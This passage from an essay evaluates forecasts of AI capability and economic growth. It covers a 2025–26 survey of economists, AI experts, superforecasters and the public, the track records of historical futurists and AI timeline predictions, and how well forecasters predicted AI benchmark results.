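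Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed five groups of people, asking for their probabilities. The survey took eight hours on average. They used answers from 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the general public.

Each person estimated how likely each of three scenarios was to best describe AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of the jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, it surpasses people in most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable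 as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

The table gives each group's median forecasts for annual growth of American GDP. It combines the company employees and policy researchers as AI experts.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029 if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
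| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' 2.5% is higher than the usual official and private forecasts of about 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, and close to the 2.4% average of the five years to 2025. The economists seem to expect a modest acceleration of productivity, partly hidden by an ageing population. They expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62.6% to 58% by 2050, a decline of 0.3% a year. If the adult population grows by 0.3% a year, the labour force stays the same size and all of the growth has to come from output per worker. Productivity would then grow faster than the American average since 1947.

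Even if AI progresses rapidly, the economists do not expect unprecedented growth. American growth last exceeded 3.5% a year over a whole decade in 1992–2001, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own survey. Growing by 3.5% a year instead of 2.5% would make the economy 25% larger by 2050. If progress is rapid, the economists see an 80% chance of growth between 1.0% and 7.0% a year in the late 2040s, a wide range that is still far below explosive growth.

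These numbers may not represent the professions well. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 finished the survey. They adjusted the economists' answers for experience and region, which changed the results little, but couldn't adjust for how busy people were or how much they expected from AI. Bayesian Investor, one of the superforecasters who took part, suspects in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) that the company employees who made time for the survey were those who saw the least effect from AI.

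### Disagreement about the economy

Forecasters can disagree because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Karger and colleagues separated the two by asking for a growth forecast under each AI scenario. They then broke down the total variance in forecasts for 2030, a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are, by source. Disagreement about the likelihood of each scenario accounted for 0.3% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within the same scenario accounted for 16.1%. The remaining five sixths reflects people's uncertainty about their own forecasts.

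This conflicts with the view that economists expect less growth than AI researchers mainly because they imagine weaker machines. But the first number is tiny partly because most respondents think the scenarios make little difference to growth. If one person gives rapid progress a 10% chance and another gives it 30%, and both think it would add 0.8 points to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.16 points. If both thought it would add 20 points, their forecasts would differ by four. The result is good evidence about why these respondents disagreed over growth to 2030, but it doesn't show that AI progress matters little.

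The scenarios also stop at 2030, so people who assume the same AI in that year may expect very different AI in 2050. The superforecaster who writes Bayesian Investor expected robots and AI to replace most human labour in the 2030s whether progress to 2030 was moderate or rapid, so the choice of scenario hardly affected his forecast for 2050.

### Why economists expect little

The economists most often expected modest growth because new technologies are adopted slowly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers spread for decades before they raised productivity much. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank that studies technology policy, notes that Thomas Edison supplied electricity to the first home in 1882, but electricity did not reach 90% of American homes until the late 1940s. ITIF expects AI to spread faster than electricity did, but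 not within five or ten years, and hopes it will return productivity growth to its 1947–2007 rate of 2.3% a year.

Bottlenecks could also limit growth. Power plants, chip factories and data centres take years to build. Employers will also keep people in some jobs after a machine can do the main task. A school bus may drive itself, but few parents would let an eight-year-old ride without an adult, so ITIF expects the bus company to keep paying someone. Several economists also doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has.

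Another reason to expect modest growth is that American growth has stayed fairly steady for 150 years despite many important new technologies. Dynan and colleagues mention that AI might similarly make up for smaller contributions from other sources. If so, AI could be as important as electricity and growth would still stay near 2%. The economists' forecast would then be correct, but its accuracy would be poor evidence that AI had done little.

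### Tools that never replaced the worker

All these comparisons are with technologies that took over some tasks and left the rest to people. People had to redesign factories to benefit from electric motors, but an AI that could do any job could also do the redesigning. Bayesian Investor argues that such AI could start new companies staffed mostly by AI, which wouldn't have to wait for old firms to reorganise or for anyone to be hired. Past adoption rates would then be a poor guide to how quickly AI would spread.

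The experiments behind Acemoglu's 27% have the same limitation, since they measured people working with an AI assistant. ITIF explains why replacement raises productivity more. If an assistant saves each of ten clerks 10% of their time, the firm gains one clerk's worth of hours, but those hours are spread across ten people and may be hard to use. If AI does one clerk's whole job, that person can produce something else.

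The objection is strongest against the forecasts for rapid progress. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output rises 25% if machines take over, for free, about 15% of the tasks people would otherwise still do. That share is still under 20% after allowing for the smaller labour force that the economists expect. This is a small share for 2050 if AI can already do most mental and physical tasks as cheaply as people in 2030. Economists could reply that robots are expensive to build and that laws will reserve many jobs for people. Some may also have expected the boom to come earlier. One wrote that if AI spread mainly between 2040 and 2045, growth in the following five years could be much lower. The survey asked only about 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, so it would miss a boom in between.

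Economists who assume that machines fully replace workers do get fast growth. Karger and colleagues cite a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse. Bayesian Investor's median forecast was that the American economy would grow by 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, making it about 260 times larger. His argument is a good reason to put more weight on very fast growth than the economists do if machines can replace workers. It gives much less support to 32% as a central forecast, which requires such machines to arrive early and factories to produce them extremely fast.

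### What the data could show by 2030

The survey's first forecasts cover 2025 to 2029. In January, CBO (2026) estimated growth of 1.9% for 2025, so the economy would have to grow about 2.65% a year for the next four years to average 2.5% over the five years. CBO's forecast averages about 1.9%. By the end of 2029 the two paths differ by 3% of GDP, which one recession could erase, so neither result would be strong evidence about AI's effect on growth.

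Growth above 5.5% a year over those five years would show that the economists were badly wrong, because their median forecast gave it only a 10% chance even if AI progressed rapidly. Ordinary growth would be weaker evidence against Bayesian Investor, who expects the effects to become obvious only around 2030. He gave a 10% chance to average growth below 11% a year from 2030 to 2050, so growth still near 2% in 2035 would be strong evidence against his forecast.

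A better test is to check first how far AI has progressed. If AI meets the description of rapid progress by the end of 2030 and growth stays below 4% for several years afterwards, the economists will have been right about bottlenecks. If AI progresses slowly and growth stays at 2.5%, their growth forecast will have been correct, but this won't be evidence for their view of what rapid progress would do. Labour force participation may give an earlier signal. With rapid progress, economists expect it to fall to 59.1% by 2030, whereas CBO projects 61.9% in 2036. A drop below 60% without a recession would be hard to explain by ageing alone.

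Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.7% gain can't be checked against national productivity figures, even in 2034. If TFP growth typically varies by 1.5 points from year to year, chance moves a ten-year average by about half a point, seven times the annual effect he predicted. His inputs are easier to check. They imply that AI will save 1.2% of all labour costs after ten years. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that ITIF cites, people who used generative AI reported saving 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, or 5.5%. If such users make up just under a quarter of the workforce, the saving already matches his total for the decade. Workers may overestimate the time they save, and time saved raises productivity only if they use it to produce more. But the comparison suggests his estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

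Industry data will provide a stronger test. If industries that use AI heavily make up a quarter of the economy and their TFP growth rises by two percentage points a year, they would add half a point to national growth, about seven times Acemoglu's figure. CSIS found no sign of such a pattern up to 2024. If it is still missing in the data for 2029, the larger estimates made with his method will be hard to defend.

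## What the forecasts have in common and where they differ

The table gives the central forecast, or pair of forecasts, from each of the nine cases, with the result as of late 2026.

| Forecast | By when | Measure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues: world population becomes infinite if its past trend continues | 2026, give or take 5.5 years | Number of people | About 8.3 billion; growth has slowed since the 1960s |
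| Simon and Newell: a computer is chess champion and proves an important theorem. Simon: machines can do any human work | 1967; 1980 or 1985 | Chess match; mathematicians' judgement; none given for all work | Chess 30 years late; theorem 29 or 59 years late, depending on which proof counts; all work not yet |
| Schwartz and Leyden: a long boom, with world output eventually doubling every 12 years | 2020 | World output | American boom ended in 2004; world output took about 22 years to double |
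| Kurzweil: $1,000 buys a brain's computing power, and the economy's growth rate doubles every decade | About 2023; every decade from 2001 | Calculations per second; GDP | 15 to 240 times too little computing; American growth about 2% a year |
| Hanson: output doubles within weeks. Roodman: output explodes | Within about a century; 2047 (median) | World output | Open, but growth is below both models |
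| Brynjolfsson: American productivity grows by more than 1.8% a year | End of 2029 | Output per hour in private business outside farming | 2.2% a year so far |
| Nordhaus: no economic singularity soon | Not before about 2100 | Six or seven economic indicators | Right so far |
| *AI 2027*: superintelligence | About the end of 2027 | No agreed test | Open; progress in 2025 ran at 65 to 75% of the forecast pace |
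| Acemoglu: AI adds about 0.7% to American TFP. Surveyed economists: GDP grows 2.5% a year | 2034; 2025 to 2029 | TFP; GDP | Open; Acemoglu's inputs already look too low |

### Kinds of error

Forecasters who started from computing power were usually right that it would grow, but expected machines to become capable too early. Vinge's thirty years, for example, ended without superhuman intelligence even though computing per dollar kept rising. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) suggest a reason. Like Shannon in 1961, they distinguish progress that takes only money and hard work, which they call grind, from progress that takes a new idea and is much harder to date. A forecast that AI will arrive once computers reach a certain speed assumes that only grind remains, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often didn't defend this assumption. The assumption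 is more plausible now than in 1957, because developers have made neural networks much more capable partly by training them with more computing power.

Other forecasters were right about a technology but wrong about its economic effect. Computers spread through business as Kahn and Wiener predicted, yet American productivity growth halved after 2004. Dan Luu, a software engineer who has scored many futurists' predictions, found the same mistake on a smaller scale in a 1998 forecast by the futurist Patrick Dixon. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to get cheaper, and concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. But few people want that many phone lines, even when they are cheap.

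Von Foerster's formula and Roodman's curve both fitted long records and then overestimated growth. A model can fit past growth well even if the causes of that growth won't last. Armstrong and Sotala propose testing such models by imagining that history had gone slightly differently in some respect the model ignores, and asking whether the pattern would still have appeared. They think Moore's law passes, since it seems to need little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe. Hanson's model of growth modes does worse because it treats the date of the Industrial Revolution as inevitable, which conflicts with any account of history in which that revolution depended partly on luck. The same test would have exposed the weakness of von Foerster's 1960 formula, because population growth would have slowed sooner if reliable contraception had spread a century earlier, and the formula doesn't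 allow for that.

Some forecasts are hard to prove wrong. Brynjolfsson and McAfee gave no date or number in 2014, and Schwartz and Leyden said growth would "eventually" reach their fastest rate. *AI 2027* has a date but no agreed test, so people may still argue in 2028 about whether it came true.

Sceptics have made errors too. Gordon's 2014 productivity forecast now looks too low, and demographers underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Developers built fluent chatbots despite the complexity brake that Allen and Greaves described. In these nine cases, the forecasts of great acceleration that can already be checked were too high, and the sceptics' largest errors were about what machines would be able to do.

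### Scores from 3% to 47%

Nine cases are too few to give a success rate, but some researchers have scored hundreds of predictions. The economist Tyler Cowen asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, and warned against picking those who became famous for being right. Karnofsky responded in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, using a study he had commissioned from Arb Research in 2022. Arb scored predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of science fiction. Because they were famous for their stories, Arb used only their nonfiction.

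Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the nonfiction the three had published. It marked each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

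| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Score without the ambiguous group | Score if that group counts as wrong | Score on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and books on their phones' screens and that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky left out the ambiguous predictions and judged the overall record fine, rating Asimov impressive and Heinlein bad. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Arb's report (Leech 2022), similarly concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

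Luu's scores were far lower. He took his futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, to avoid choosing them for their results, and graded their predictions as written. Dixon got 10%, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, based on the part of Kaku's 1997 book that Luu read. Luu couldn't score the others precisely. Alvin Toffler's predictions, for instance, were mostly too vague, and most of Gerard O'Neill's were for 2081.

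Luu counts near misses as wrong, but this explains little of the gap between the two studies. Counting every ambiguous forecast as wrong would lower the three writers' combined score only from 44% to 37%.

The treatment of vague predictions matters more. Arb marked as right a statement that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Luu would leave it out because it could never be wrong. Removing such statements lowers a score, since judges nearly always count them as hits. But to bring the combined score down to Dixon's 10%, Luu would have to remove at least 139 of the 171 hits, so some of the gap probably comes from differences between the forecasters. Luu's futurists tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth or quantum physics, to every subject.

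Easy predictions also raise scores. Heinlein's hits included the forecast that nobody would travel through time, and he did very badly once Karnofsky looked only at difficult predictions. Many of Clarke's hits were predictions that progress would be unexciting. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his bets, mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims. This strategy wins bets, but as Luu points out, someone who uses it will never predict a big change until it is already very likely.

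Even judges who use the same rules disagree. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used an AI model to find and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. The model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both found. Scores for Kurzweil's predictions range from Luu's 7% to Kurzweil's own 86%.

These percentages mean little without a baseline, as Karnofsky partly concedes when he says there is no clear benchmark for "fine". The most relevant part of Arb's data for judging forecasts of acceleration is the difficult predictions about technology that gave a definite date. Only 25 of the 458 predictions are of this kind, of which 11 were right, 7 were wrong and 7 were ambiguous or near misses. This is much better than Luu's futurists managed, but the sample is small and none of it concerns economic growth.

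Karnofsky argues that modern forecasts about AI deserve more trust than the writers' casual remarks, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them and state probabilities. Luu replies that this care can be superficial. Bio Anchors, a report Karnofsky relies on, estimates the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. By Luu's account, its estimate depends mainly on how much cheaper computing becomes, ranging from 34% if computing gets no cheaper after 2025 to 88% if it becomes free. Bio Anchors gave little justification for the fall in price it assumed, and the people who wrote it were not semiconductor experts. A probability from such a model can't be more reliable than that assumption.

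### AI about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala studied only forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced 95 predictions made since 1950 to one date each, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. Of these, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. One popular explanation is that such a date is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to disprove the forecast during that researcher's career.

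Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. They found little support for it. In the 55 cases where they could estimate a forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same data, predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years ahead. The expected date therefore became about a year later for each year that passed, much as Roodman's did between 2000 and 2019.

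This pattern doesn't prove that the forecasters were biased. If AI needs a breakthrough that has the same 3.4% chance of happening every year, the median date is always 20 years away, because

$$(1-0.034)^{20} \approx 0.5$$

A forecaster who believed this could reasonably have said in both 1970 and 2010 that AI was twenty years away. But someone who claims to see steady progress towards AI should expect the remaining time to shrink.

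Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave almost the same answers, which became one of the paper's best-known results. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this result was mistaken because they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. They thought it recorded whether an expert had made the prediction, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. Good and Kurzweil, among others, appeared in both groups.

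Armstrong then sorted the forecasters again. "AGI researchers" here means people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The forecasts cluster strongly only among AGI researchers and futurists. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* estimates the gap between AGI researchers' forecasts and those of other AI researchers at about five years for the most optimistic members of each group, and at least sixty years for the least optimistic. This may be because AGI researchers know more about the subject, or because people who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it.

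In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but defended the paper's main conclusion that experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive. That conclusion doesn't depend on the misread column, because experts' predicted dates differ by decades, many have already passed, and psychologists find that people develop little expertise at tasks where they never learn whether they were right.

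Later surveys of AI researchers show how unstable such dates are. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* reports that the median date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 survey also gave 2116 for machines that can do every job. These two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because a job is a collection of tasks.

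### Forecasts of the next few years

Forecasts of specific abilities over a few years give experts the feedback that forecasts of human-level AI lack. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing good Python code. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the answers six and a half years later using the Brier score, the average squared error of a set of probabilities:

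$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of milestones, $p_i$ is the forecast probability of milestone $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if that milestone happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The researchers' median forecasts were about right on the overall pace. They implied that about nine milestones would have happened, and Levermore counted ten. The forecasts scored 0.21, and would have scored worse if the researchers had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long or to come 1.5 times as fast.

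The researchers were worse at judging which milestones would come first. Someone who gave every milestone the same 9 in 32 chance would have scored about 0.22, almost as well as they did, though Levermore's rounding made the researchers' score slightly worse. AI progressed faster than they expected in writing and programming, and slower in games and robotics.

Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament and found that forecasters underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of its abilities, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, though this could be chance. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts as a whole showed no bias. Most of the questions closed before or soon after the release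 of ChatGPT, so the results may not apply to later years.

Other studies also find that forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews contests that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. On MATH, a set of competition problems, AI did better than forecasters had thought at all likely. Superforecasters on the site Hypermind underestimated it the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

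A larger tournament had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022, and 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. On AI, however, both groups expected too little, and superforecasters were further off, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

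Forecasters haven't always made this mistake. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that median forecasts were about right on two of five benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, a cybersecurity test called Cybench. Epoch suspects that some people hadn't extrapolated the existing trend and others expected AI companies to be reluctant to publish high scores. In 2026, progress again surprised at least one careful forecaster, who wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* that a January forecast of AI's time horizon looked clearly too conservative by early March.

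A median can also hide forecasters who expected much more. In a more recent survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median forecasts of AI's performance on a test of hard programming problems were low. But the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the problems by 2030. Scoring these forecasts later will help show whose other forecasts deserve more weight.

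Forecasters have underestimated AI's results on benchmarks, which is a good reason to expect somewhat better results on future tests than the median expert does. But this is weak evidence for raising forecasts of economic growth, since the Metaculus forecasters underestimated benchmark results and not the economy.

### Which failures count

People remember forecasts that were spectacularly right or wrong, or that included a joke, such as von Foerster's use of his birthday. The share of famous forecasts that came true is therefore a poor estimate of how often such forecasts succeed. Forecasters also distort the record by publicising their correct predictions. Luu notes that someone with 20 correct predictions looks brilliant to readers who don't know that the person made 500.

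Luu's own comparison has a version of this problem. None of the futurists on Wikipedia's list did well, so he added people he remembered as accurate. They included the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who foresaw much of the internet's importance. Luu concluded that they did well because they knew their fields in depth. But a group chosen for its success can't show how many equally knowledgeable people failed. Luu mentions one of them, Microsoft's Steve Ballmer, who was sure that the iPhone would never win a significant share of the market.

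Forecasts of something that hasn't happened yet have a different bias. Until human-level AI exists, every forecast of it whose date has passed has failed, and the later ones remain open. By 2012, 15 of the 95 predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data had failed and none had succeeded, but the count would have been the same whether human-level AI was going to arrive in 2030 or never.

Past failures also matter less if the proposed cause didn't exist at the time. Suppose someone knows of eight failed forecasts of a great acceleration. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough formula for cases with little evidence, puts the chance of success after $n$ failures in a row at

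$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

With eight failures, the formula gives 10%. If only two of the eight involved the cause that the new forecast relies on, it gives 25%. The formula is too crude to give a real probability, but it shows how much the estimate depends on which failures are relevant.

The AIs that do research in Alexander's loop didn't exist in 1985 or 2020, so the failures of Simon's forecast and of the long boom are weak evidence against the loop. Computing did get much cheaper after 2001, however, so the absence of faster growth counts fully against Kurzweil's argument.

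Anyone can claim that this time the cause is new, because the latest technology never has a long record. The claim deserves weight only if the forecaster can show that the cause is now present and say how soon it should have an effect. AI already does a growing share of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI. If that share keeps rising for several years but progress doesn't keep speeding up, that will be evidence against the loop.
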